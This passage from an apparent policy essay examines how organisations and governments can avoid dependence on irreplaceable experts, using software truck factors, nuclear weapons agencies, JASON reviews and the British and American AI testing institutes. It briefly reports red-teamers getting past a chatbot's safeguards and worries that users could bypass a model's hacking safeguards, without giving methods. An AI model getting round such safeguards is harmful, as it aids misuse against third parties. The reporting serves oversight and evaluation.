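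When DeepSeek imitated o1 in four months, it already had an experienced team and its own large models. o1 had also shown that the approach could work, much as Hiroshima had shown the Soviet government that an atomic bomb was possible. DeepSeek's speed shows how soon one skilled team can match another, not how soon a lab could replace its own researchers. An overseer whose whole team has left must first find a skilled team, and the people who could form one probably work for its competitors.

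### Trying the documents on a second team

An overseer cannot tell from reading documents whether they are complete. Someone who can't do the work won't notice what is missing, and an expert may fill the gaps from memory without realizing it. Like the mechanics in Crozier's tobacco factories, the experts who write the documents also have a reason to leave things out, because each page makes them easier to replace. Even honest experts leave things out because they are busy or because a step seems too obvious to mention.

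Documents reduce an overseer's dependence on experts only if a second team has used them to do the work. To test them, the overseer could pick one essential task and give the documents to competent people who have never done it, while the authors stay out of the room. The newcomers would write down every question they could not answer, and someone other than the authors would check the result. Some questions will have simple answers that belong in the documents. Others will come up again even after the authors have answered them, which suggests that the newcomers need practice or a teacher.

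The time the newcomers take is also a better estimate of the replacement time than anyone's opinion, and a wrong estimate can be expensive. In the earlier example of a company facing a $100 million demand, refusing would cost $90 million on average if a new team could take over in six months, so the company should refuse. But if the documents are worse than they look and the new team needs ten months, refusing would cost $150 million, and the company would learn only after the experts had left that it should have given in.

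One successful trial of written instructions doesn't show that they will keep working, because the conditions of the work change. A second team following good instructions in the 1980s, with the ingredients and cleaning methods of the time, would probably have made Fogbank without anyone learning that it depended on an impurity. The overseer needs to repeat the trial when a supplier, a machine or a cleaning process changes.

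## How can an organization find out whom it cannot lose, and prepare for their leaving?

An organization can count the people who have worked on each part of a system, or send an expert away for two weeks and see what stops. It can then train deputies, pay people to stay or restrict where they may work next. Most of these measures deal with one departure at a time, so they help much less when a whole team threatens to leave.

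### Counting the people who know each part

Programmers call the number of people whose loss would cripple a project its *truck factor*, as in how many would have to be hit by a truck. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimates it from records of who changed which file. The program first works out who knows each file well enough to maintain it. Developers earn credit for creating the file and for each change they make, and lose a little when others change it. Creating a file counts about as much as seven later changes. The program treats the top scorer as an author of the file, along with anyone who scores more than three-quarters as much.

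The program then removes the author with the most files and checks how many files still have an author. It repeats this until fewer than half do. The truck factor is the number of people it has removed.

Suppose a project has ten files. Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 5 to 8, and Carla of files 9 and 10. The program removes Ana first, which leaves files 1 to 4 without an author. Six of the ten files still have an author, so the program continues and removes Ben. Now only Carla's two files have an author, and the truck factor is two. If Ben had never worked on files 5 and 6, removing Ana would have left only four files with an author, and the truck factor would have been one.

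Avelino and colleagues ran the program on 133 popular projects whose code is public. In 34% of them the truck factor was one, and in another 31% it was two. The core of Linux, an operating system with thousands of contributors, had a truck factor of 57. They asked the developers whether losing the people the program had identified would put the project in trouble. Developers of 30 projects agreed at least partly, and those of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over.

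They had some evidence for that. Two of the projects had already lost their only essential author and survived. In one, problems went unsolved for a long time until another developer offered to take charge. The other had thorough documentation and people willing to teach newcomers. A third project, which its original company had stopped maintaining, was almost inactive.

The measure treats all files as equally important. If Carla's two files handle every customer's payments, her departure could be the most damaging of the three, but the program would rate her the least important. The measure also gives credit for old work, though one developer told Avelino and colleagues that even the original author of old enough code has to approach it with fresh eyes. It counts only what people have changed in the code, so it misses someone who knows why the team rejected an earlier design or whom to call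 when a supplier fails.

Small errors in the records can also make a project seem safer than it is, because someone who uses two email addresses can look like two people. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026), which calculated a similar measure for 189.9 million projects, found that merging such duplicates could only lower the estimates.

The larger problem for AI labs is that AI models now write much of the code. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that this invalidates measures based on authorship. An engineer who approved a thousand lines from an AI model may be recorded as their author without being able to repair them. A lab that relied on the truck factor could therefore think it has several experts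 on a system when it has none.

### What happens after a sudden death

Counting authors shows who might be hard to replace. To measure the effect of losing someone, economists have studied sudden deaths, because they are unrelated to how the work was going, whereas people often resign when a project is already failing or a rival is growing.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly in mid-career and their coauthors at American medical schools, a total of 5,267 coauthor-star pairs. Compared with similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived, the coauthors published 5 to 8% less, adjusted for quality, and did not recover. The decline was larger for those who worked on the most closely related topics. But it was not significantly larger for those who had worked with the star recently, so the loss of help on current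 projects can't explain all of it, and the coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas as well.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to research fields after 452 such deaths, some of which followed long illnesses. The star's collaborators published 20.7% less in the field, while other researchers published 8.6% more, making up for the collaborators' decline within five years. The other researchers' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of these researchers had done little in the field while the star was alive, apparently because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

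Someone can therefore look irreplaceable partly because possible replacements stay away. But the newcomers mostly did different work instead of building on the star's, so the field's recovery would be little help to an overseer that wanted a particular project finished.

Ordinary workers are also harder to replace than employers tend to report. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, compared about 34,000 small German firms where a worker had died unexpectedly to similar firms with no such death. The other workers' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, whereas they would not have changed if firms could easily hire a substitute. Those workers also became more likely to stay. Over five years, a firm's remaining workers together earned about €4,241 more, or 13% of the dead worker's annual pay.

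The gains went mainly to workers in the same occupation as the person who died, because the firm now needed them more. When a manager or a highly skilled specialist died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, presumably because their work had depended on that person. The difference between interchangeable and essential workers, which matters in bargaining models, thus appears in the wages of ordinary firms.

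From these changes, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of a year's salary, or €26,000 to €111,000 for someone earning €40,000. Surveys of firms' recruitment and training costs usually find about one month's pay. The larger figures depend on an economic model, but they include costs that personnel departments would not record, such as raises for colleagues who might otherwise leave. Costs were higher where few people nearby did the same kind of work.

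These firms had fewer than 30 employees, and each lost one person without warning. A lab that loses 50 researchers to a rival in a month has warning, but it also loses the colleagues who could have filled in for them. The German estimates are therefore a poor guide to a mass departure, which probably costs more per person. Jäger and colleagues found that even in ordinary firms, each additional hire costs more than the last.

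### An agency that dismissed people it needed

The US government discovered that it needed some of its nuclear weapons staff only after dismissing them. On February 13, 2025, as part of a campaign to cut the federal workforce, it dismissed many employees at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The next day it began trying to get them back.

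Reports of how many people lost their jobs range from 177 to 400. NNSA (2025) told Senator Edward Markey that it had issued 177 termination notices, rescinded 150 and kept 27. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers* (2025) reports that officials told the Associated Press up to 350 people were dismissed, with all but 28 dismissals reversed by late on February 14. *Trump administration fires nearly 50 nuclear security office employees* (Wehner, 2025) reports that Reuters' sources counted 325. *Dismissed nuclear bomb specialists recalled by Energy Department* (Natter, 2025) gives a range of 300 to 400.

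Some of the gap may come from how the dismissals happened. NPR's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025) reported that some employees heard they had lost their jobs but never received written notice. An official count of notices would leave them out. The Energy Department first said it had dismissed fewer than 50 people, mostly in administrative and clerical jobs. That roughly describes the 27 who stayed dismissed, although they included two engineers, but not the first wave, which hit the office at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers reassemble warheads, especially hard.

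The people who chose whom to dismiss started from a list of about 300 employees on probation. Under federal rules, that list included experienced staff who had recently been promoted to supervisor as well as new hires. NNSA told Markey that it had evaluated each position for its effect on national security. If it did, it probably did most of that evaluation after sending the notices, since it withdrew 85% of them.

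The agency could tell who was hard to replace when it had to. Under a separate program that paid federal employees to resign, it had obtained exemptions for 503 posts, including those of 374 agents who transport nuclear weapons and materials and 122 nuclear engineers and program managers, citing their critical work and the complex, rigorous training it required. GAO found that the Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office lost 409 employees in the 2025 fiscal year, three-quarters of them through the resignation program, and that almost half of the 409 had jobs critical to the office's mission.

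NNSA could not immediately reach everyone it wanted back, and some hesitated to return. By February 25, its acting head said they had all returned (Salem, 2025, *Acting NNSA head says unfired employees have been contacted, returned to work*). The quick reversal limited the damage, because few people can find and accept another job within days. But USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* reports that the episode hurt morale at an agency that already needed about 700 more people. One employee asked NPR why anyone would want these jobs now.

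None of the dismissed staff had threatened to leave, and few of them designed weapons. Contractors do most of that work, and NNSA's roughly 1,800 federal staff oversee more than 55,000 contractor employees, according to GAO. The government had therefore come close to weakening its own oversight of the laboratories.

### Deputies, rotation and compulsory leave

The easiest way to find out whom an organization needs is to plan temporary absences. A named deputy who has already done the job makes this possible. *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering* (2026) proposes rotating programmers in pairs until at least three people understand how to operate each critical component. It also suggests that managers reward teaching in performance reviews, since teaching leaves an expert less time for the other work she is judged on.

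Passing knowledge on one-to-one is less reliable. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports on interviews at a national space research center, where six of ten participants said knowledge of past failures was lost as people joined and left their teams. One of them had a senior colleague who left after she arrived. Another thought one-to-one teaching could not keep up when someone joined and someone left every six months.

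Even a well-trained deputy may side with the person she is supposed to replace. OpenAI's board had a successor ready when it dismissed Sam Altman, but within three days her name was at the top of the letter demanding his return. A deputy protects an organization when one expert falls ill, takes a better offer or quarrels with it. To protect against a group acting together, an overseer also needs people outside the group who can do the work. Rotating jobs within one close team does not produce them.

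Banks use compulsory leave to see whether work can continue without a particular employee. In the mid-1990s the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation advised banks to make employees in sensitive jobs take at least two consecutive weeks off each year, while someone else did their work. The main purpose was to catch fraud. A trader who hides losses has to keep adjusting the records, so the losses tend to come to light when a colleague takes over. Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorized trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken hardly any leave the year before.

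During the same two weeks, colleagues can also find out what only the absent person can do by listing every question they cannot answer and every task they postpone. The test doesn't work if they phone her or if she finishes everything difficult in advance. It can also miss rare problems. If a problem that only she can solve comes up about once a month, there is a 37% chance that it will occur during her two weeks away. If it comes up once a year, the chance is about 4%. Even repeated tests would not have revealed that the United States had forgotten how to make the warhead material Fogbank, because for years nobody needed to make it.

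An overseer could make the test harder by sending several members of a team away at once. Few organizations would accept the lost work, but a lab could do it between training runs, or start with the three people its engineers consult most often.

### Lists of key staff and a second laboratory

Since the financial crisis, regulators have required large banks to prepare resolution plans, which explain how the authorities could sell or wind down a failed bank without a panic. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have asked banks to identify the staff they would need during that process and plan how to keep them. This addresses the problem the US government faced at AIG, where nobody at headquarters fully knew whom the company owed retention payments or why.

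A list of the people an organization cannot lose is useful only if whoever writes it knows who does the work. It is easy to name senior managers and miss the person who understands how two old computer systems exchange data, who may be four levels below them. A good list also includes what each person does that nobody else can, who comes closest to being able to do it, and how long that person would need to learn. The list must stay secret, because if it leaks, competitors learn whom to hire and everyone on it learns that they could ask for more money.

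The American nuclear weapons program uses a more expensive safeguard, a second laboratory. Under a process introduced around 2010, Livermore and its older rival, Los Alamos, each have a team that independently assesses the other's warheads, using its own computer codes. The reviewers can follow a technical argument that officials in Washington could not, and their own reputations don't depend on the design.

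Having two laboratories also lets the government move work from one to the other. It has transferred responsibility for the W80 warhead from Los Alamos, which designed it, to Livermore. A laboratory that threatened to stop working on a warhead therefore couldn't be sure that the government had no one else to maintain it.

The arrangement works badly when both laboratories want the same thing, as they did in opposing Carter's test ban. Reviewing is also easier than designing, so a second team that only reviews the first team's results will slowly lose the ability to replace it. In 2015 a committee of the National Academies found that the laboratories reviewed each other's work well but had too few chances to compete on complete designs, and recommended giving them more practice.

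AI labs compete, but no overseer can use them in this way. OpenAI's board had no right to ask Anthropic's researchers to inspect its models or finish its training runs. The board explored a merger with Anthropic in 2023, but the talks ended almost at once. A government could pay two labs to check each other, but each would have to show its most valuable secrets to its closest rival. A company could set up two teams, but it would have to divide its best people and its computers between them.

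### Making it slower to leave

Some employers try to gain time through the employment contract. A *notice period* requires employees to give weeks or months of warning before they leave, and they can spend that time teaching a successor. Under *garden leave*, the employer keeps paying them during the notice period but has them stay home, where they cannot learn anything new or copy files. A *non-compete clause* bars them from joining a rival for a set time after they leave.

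These terms make a rival's offer worth less. If a researcher must wait a year, her knowledge of training methods may be out of date by the time she starts, so the rival will pay less for it. Michigan began to allow non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently because its legislature repealed an old ban by mistake. A 2009 study by Matt Marx and two colleagues found that inventors there became about 8% less likely to change employers than inventors in states that kept their bans.

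California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has refused to enforce nearly all non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century, and employees there can usually quit without notice. British courts enforce the clauses if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used them for some staff in Britain, for six months for some developers and up to a year for some senior researchers, who remained on full pay. Google said it used them selectively, to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that staff contacted him every week in despair about how to escape the clauses.

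Garden leave keeps knowledge from a competitor, but the employer loses the person's work just as quickly, so non-compete clauses mainly strengthen an overseer that is willing to see the work stop. If one-year clauses had bound OpenAI's staff in 2023, Microsoft could not have continued the research with them until late 2024, and some employees would have hesitated to sign the letter. The directors could also have been more confident that the research would not resume elsewhere. But if the staff had left anyway, OpenAI would still have had nobody to train its models.

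They also cause problems that appear only later. People with good offers from several labs can refuse to join one that would bind them for a year, and those who stay because they have no choice may stop suggesting ideas. A notice period that people spend working is usually more useful to an overseer, because the organization then has to manage without them for less time. But it depends on their goodwill, since a contract that requires someone to come to the office for three months cannot make her explain everything she knows.

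### What a retention payment buys

The size of a retention payment depends on both sides' alternatives. Suppose a rival would pay an engineer $3 million more over the next year, and losing her now would cost her employer $20 million. She will stay for anything over $3 million, and the employer is better off paying anything under $20 million than losing her. If they split the difference, she gets $11.5 million, nearly four times the extra pay the rival offered.

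If a colleague learns most of her job by the end of the year, losing her would then cost only $4 million, and the next payment would be about $3.5 million. If the employer trains nobody, it will owe her another $11.5 million each year. The first payment is worthwhile mainly because it gives someone else a year to learn her job.

But the engineer is usually the only person who could teach that colleague, and doing so would cost her $8 million at the next negotiation. An employer that wants a successor should therefore pay part of the retention payment only if someone else has done the job without help. Payments tied only to a date suit a business that is closing, as AIG Financial Products was.

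If everyone's payment falls due on the same day, they can all leave the day after without losing money, which makes a group departure easier to organize. Spreading the dates over a year means that on any given day most of the team would still lose money by leaving.

### When the government dismissed its air traffic controllers

On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter work week, although the law forbade federal employees to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, and on August 5 he dismissed the more than 11,000 who had not.

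On the first day of the strike, airlines cancelled about half their flights. Within about a week they were flying about three-quarters of their normal schedules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had prepared for a strike, limited traffic at the busiest airports and staffed the control rooms with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 controllers from the armed forces. That December, safety investigators concluded that the system was operating safely, though they worried about fatigue.

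Officials expected to restore normal staffing in about two years, but it took closer to ten. Controllers need years of training, much of it at the airport or center where they will work, and fewer experienced people were left to teach them. The government did not lift its ban on rehiring the strikers until 1993.

The time needed to replace the staff therefore depended on how much of the service had to be restored. The government could restore half the service at once and most of it within days, but rebuilding a full staff took a decade. An overseer facing a threat should ask how much of the work it could keep going after a day, a month and a year, and whether that would be acceptable. For an AI lab, the answer would probably differ by type of work. The lab might keep its existing products running with a small part of its staff, while the training of its next model stopped.

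The controllers were in a weak position in other ways. The government was almost the only employer of civilian controllers in the United States, so they had little prospect of doing the same work elsewhere. Their supervisors had been controllers themselves. The government could also tolerate cancelled flights, although airlines and passengers bore much of the cost. It refused to give in to the strikers and kept the service running on its own terms, but only because it had prepared substitutes and could accept a reduced service for a time. OpenAI's board had prepared neither substitutes nor a reduced service in 2023, and its staff had a job offer from Microsoft.

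### What AI labs have published about succession

AI labs have published very little about who could replace their most important researchers. They have explained more about who would control the company.

Anthropic filed the most detailed document, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October before selling shares to the public. An independent trust may elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders will share control of a company that casts 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The filing calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

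Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads these rules as letting the founders run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. This succession plan settles who may choose the next chief executive, but the trust would still need researchers willing to work for that person. Other employees will hold a special class of shares with votes on limited matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's staff would have a formal say in some disputes of the kind that OpenAI's staff could win in 2023 only by threatening to leave.

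Nolan reports that the filing also treats the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk to the business. Companies that sell shares to the public routinely warn investors that they depend on particular people. These warnings help protect a company from lawsuits if someone leaves, but investors and regulators can rarely learn from them how long it would take to replace that person.

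No leading AI lab is known to have published an estimate of how long it would need to replace the people who lead its training runs, or the results of a trial in which it managed without them. Labs have good reasons not to name these people, since rivals could try to recruit them. But they could report, without names, how many essential tasks only one person has ever done, and later report whether a second person has done each of them unaided. A board can demand the names in private, and it would learn most by asking before it has a dispute with any of those people.

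## Can governments build enough expertise of their own to oversee the experts?

A government can hire enough experts to check what a laboratory or company tells it. Sometimes a dozen well-chosen people are enough, but taking over the work would require many more. Britain and the United States both employ people who test AI models, but neither has a public team that could replace the staff of a leading lab.

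In Aghion and Tirole's model, experts who work for the government raise E, the overseer's chance of learning the facts before it decides. The US Treasury learned the details of AIG's bonuses only two weeks before they were due, and a few people reading the contracts could have told it months earlier. Experts from outside a laboratory also give the overseer someone else to quote when it has to persuade a legislature. But knowing the facts does little against experts' threats to leave. To withstand those threats, an overseer needs other people who can do the job, like the supervisors who ran American air traffic control rooms during the 1981 strike.

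### A second opinion on nuclear testing

JASON is a group of independent scientists, most of them university physicists, who have advised the US government since 1960. They hold security clearances, choose their own new members and spend part of each summer answering questions from government agencies. In 1995 the Energy Department asked them whether the country needed more nuclear tests to keep its weapons reliable. The weapons laboratories had long resisted a complete test ban, and the Clinton administration was deciding whether a treaty should still allow small explosions.

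Sidney Drell, who chaired the panel of fourteen, had advised Hazel O'Leary two years earlier to go ahead with the laboratories' tests, so he was hard to dismiss as an opponent of testing. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) reported high confidence in the existing weapons. They based this on more than 1,000 past tests, about 150 of them on modern types in the previous 20 years, and then considered what tests of different sizes would add.

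| Size of explosion | What the panel concluded |
|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds of TNT | Nobody had made a persuasive case that such tests would detect small losses of performance |
| Up to 100 tons | A partial and possibly misleading guide to performance |
| About 500 tons | Some added confidence, but only if the tests never stopped |
| Above about 10,000 tons | Possibly necessary to certify the repair of a serious fault, which the panel did not expect |

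*The 1995 JASON panel's view of nuclear tests, by size.*

The 500-ton limit mattered most because some officials saw it as a compromise. The first stage of a modern warhead contains a gas that fuses during the explosion and greatly increases its power, and a 500-ton test is large enough to show whether the gas ignites. But the worry was about replacement parts that factories would make decades later, perhaps by new methods, and only testing those parts could resolve it. A few years of small tests before a permanent ban would therefore do little for the weapons' reliability, and allowing such tests forever would mean giving up a complete ban.

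The panel's summary is dated August 3. The next day, a senator read an excerpt aloud during a debate over $50 million for the smallest kind of test, and the Energy Department released the whole summary. On August 11, Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on explosions of any size.

JASON's opinion made it harder to argue that small tests were worth a weaker treaty, but it did not replace the opinion of the laboratory directors, whose assurances Clinton still cited in his announcement. It did not end the dispute in Congress either. One senator who favored more experiments was still waiting for the laboratories' own report, and he said in a speech in the Congressional Record that the debate should go on until all the facts were out.

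The panel could judge the laboratories partly because some of its members had worked there. Robert Peurifoy had been a vice president at Sandia, Seymour Sack had designed weapons at Livermore, and John Richter and John Kammerdiener had designed them at Los Alamos. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, objected to such ties in *Stockpile Stewardship*, its comments on an earlier JASON study. It argued that JASON could not be independent when many members, including Drell, were closely connected to the Energy Department, and complained that nobody had asked JASON whether individual projects were worth their cost.

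The ties were hard to avoid, because almost everyone who could judge a bomb design had learned how at the laboratories. The complaint about the questions is harder to answer, because an agency that decides what its reviewers study can leave out subjects on which it doesn't want to hear their findings.

### How long does plutonium last?

Congress got around that problem by ordering a review itself. A defense law for 2005 required JASON to examine how long pits, the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons, would last. The government had earlier estimated 45 years, and it based its case for making new pits largely on that figure, according to the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs.

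By 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore had raised their estimate of the minimum lifetime of most pits to 85 years. They had studied data from old nuclear tests, run laboratory experiments and simulated the effects of aging. JASON judged their method scientifically valid and concluded that most types of pit would last more than 100 years. NNSA reported that the laboratories had already proposed remedies for the rest or begun to apply them.

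JASON depended on the laboratories' evidence throughout. It could find a weak argument or an overly cautious estimate, but it would have had trouble noticing results that the laboratories had left out. In this case, JASON was more optimistic about how long pits last than the laboratories, which stood to gain work if pits aged quickly.

The finding hurt plans for a new weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The American Physical Society noted in 2007 that the finding had called the need for the warhead into doubt. Congress refused to fund the project for 2008, though members also wanted to see a clearer nuclear strategy first. Support for new pits still recovered, and in 2019 Congress required the agency to develop the capacity to make 80 a year. JASON (2019) reviewed pit aging again that year and, in a short letter, urged the government to restart production soon while studying aging further.

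A new JASON study has since found that plutonium pits are "aging slowly", which may complicate the case for large-scale production, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*. The requirement for 80 a year still stands. The agency wants some of the new pits for new warheads, so the finding about old pits doesn't settle how many to make.

In July 2026 the government provided the unclassified summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) with its contents blacked out, though a legible copy was online by August. By contrast, in 1995 the public could read JASON's conclusions within a day.

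Agencies can also stop asking for JASON's advice. In 2002 a Pentagon research agency dropped the group because it would not admit members the agency had chosen. In 2019 the Pentagon let its main contract with JASON lapse. The NNSA, whose laboratories JASON reviews, kept the group going.

### Two AI institutes

Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023. Its staff, who include former employees of OpenAI and Google, try to make AI models give dangerous help and then tell the companies how they did it. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), one team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced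 the model.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Fewer than in Britain |
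| Access to unreleased models | Companies grant it voluntarily | Companies grant it voluntarily |
| Publication | Publishes some findings and keeps others private | Has stopped publishing its research |
| Own power to block a release | None | None |

*The two institutes in late 2026.*

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. Its budget is growing, and HM Treasury promised it another £120 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

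The American center has had trouble keeping a director. One director lost the job in April 2026 within days of being hired. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the arrangement as informal. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it money and influence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee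 approved a bill in June that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding. This would make the center harder for one administration to close, but it would not prevent staff from leaving.

Britain's institute has at least managed to warn the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On November 29 it wrote to him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this. It added that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham published the letter the next day and promised to seek an international agreement.

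The letter was one of Burnham's reasons for acting. He said that people in the AI companies had also told him that governments needed to intervene, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). JASON's advice in 1995 was worth more to the White House because it differed from what the laboratories preferred. Nobody knows yet how much influence the institute's advice would have if the industry were united against it.

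The institute also lacks the legal means to win such a dispute. It receives no information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give it binding powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) still asked companies to be transparent and offered to evaluate their models.

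A government that hires experts to reduce its dependence on a company starts to depend on those experts instead, and they can burn out too. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the institute's staff had taken leave because of mental-health difficulties, according to the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The report described anxiety and exhaustion among people who study what AI might do to society. "Several" could mean a small share of the staff, and the account doesn't show how much the absences affected testing. But some of the institute's specialists are hard to replace, and a candidate for its red team can face six or seven stages of assessment before security checks.

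### Stopping a release and setting its terms

The US government showed in June 2026 that it needed very little public expertise to stop a release. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and then design a framework that developers could join voluntarily. Participants would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days.

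Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law, on export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict who may receive sensitive technology, and they can cover foreigners inside the United States as well as customers abroad. Fortune reported that the ban included Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality overnight.

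Officials worried that users might get around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain hacking-related tasks, such as finding flaws in software. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The firm knew of no earlier case of export controls being used this way. On June 30 the department lifted the controls. Anthropic mentioned no conditions in its notice, which Willison (2026) quotes, and access began to return on July 1.

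To issue the ban, officials needed legal authority and a credible report that the safeguards could fail. One successful demonstration would have been enough, even if nobody in government understood why it worked. The ban may have made the safeguards harder to fix by keeping Anthropic's foreign engineers away from the model.

Setting the terms of a safe release takes much more knowledge. Officials would have to learn how often the method works and whether a fix also stops variations on it. They would also have to compare the model with others that hackers can already use, and decide how much help to withhold from network defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers.

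Testing is also much better at showing that a safeguard fails than that it works. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and every attempt fails. They can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. If users made a million similar attempts, as many as 3,000 could succeed. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million failed attempts in a row. Even then, the result would assume that attackers behave like the testers, but real attackers share whatever works.

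In practice, approving a model means testing it, having the company fix it and testing it again until somebody decides to stop. The British institute already does the testing but cannot make a company wait for the results. The US Commerce Department could make Anthropic wait, but the US government spends about $10 million a year on its specialist testing center.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed it would, under government pressure, first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. Vetting customers limits who can misuse the model but doesn't make the model itself safer. It is familiar work for security agencies and requires little understanding of the model.

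Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both argued that the voluntary arrangement had become compulsory in practice, although the two think tanks have different politics. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but kept it secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test would help companies train their models to pass it. But outsiders then cannot tell whether officials are applying a technical standard or deciding case by case. Officials might prefer case-by-case decisions because they lack the expertise to write a clear standard, or because they like having discretion.

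### Finding the people

Britain's AI Security Institute has its own pay scale for technical staff, separate from the civil service's usual one. In September 2026 it advertised salaries from £65,000 to £145,000 for its *Misuse Red Team*. At the top of that range, £70,395 was a technical allowance, which nearly doubled the ordinary salary.

The institute's pay still falls far short of what companies offer. Senior researchers at Google DeepMind reportedly earn about 2.5 to ten times the institute's top advertised salary. Paying just 20 people £1 million each would take 30% of the institute's annual budget and would annoy colleagues doing similar work for a seventh as much. The institute has nonetheless hired people who turned down packages worth millions. Some of them call the job a government "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay.

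Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the government, avoid the pay problem if the employer keeps paying that person's salary. But someone on loan from an AI company will have to judge her employer or its competitors and then return to her old job. People lent by universities and intelligence agencies have less of a conflict of interest, but fewer of them have trained a large model.

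Fellowships bring in people earlier in their careers. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes one, the Astra Fellowship, which helps newcomers enter AI safety work. It also describes a training course that has reached more than 400 civil servants. Such a course can teach officials what to ask, but not how to check a difficult answer. Fellows tend to leave about when they become useful. Wallich, who manages the fellowship, warns that public institutions are adding safety staff more slowly than private AI research is growing.

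Many of those who leave will go to the companies they tested. An official who hopes for a job at a lab may go easy on it, or may try to impress it by finding a flaw that everybody else missed. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and three colleagues found that, among lawyers who enforced US securities law, those who later took private jobs had generally been tougher on the firms they pursued. There were exceptions, particularly among lawyers based in Washington.

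Banning staff from joining a tested company for a year or two after they leave would reduce the temptation, but it would also put off recruits who are attracted by a short spell in government. Financial ties are easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value.

### Finding out without asking the labs

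Governments could also license outside auditors to inspect AI companies, so that they wouldn't have to hire every expert themselves. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired pollution auditors. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors hired the usual way to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit.

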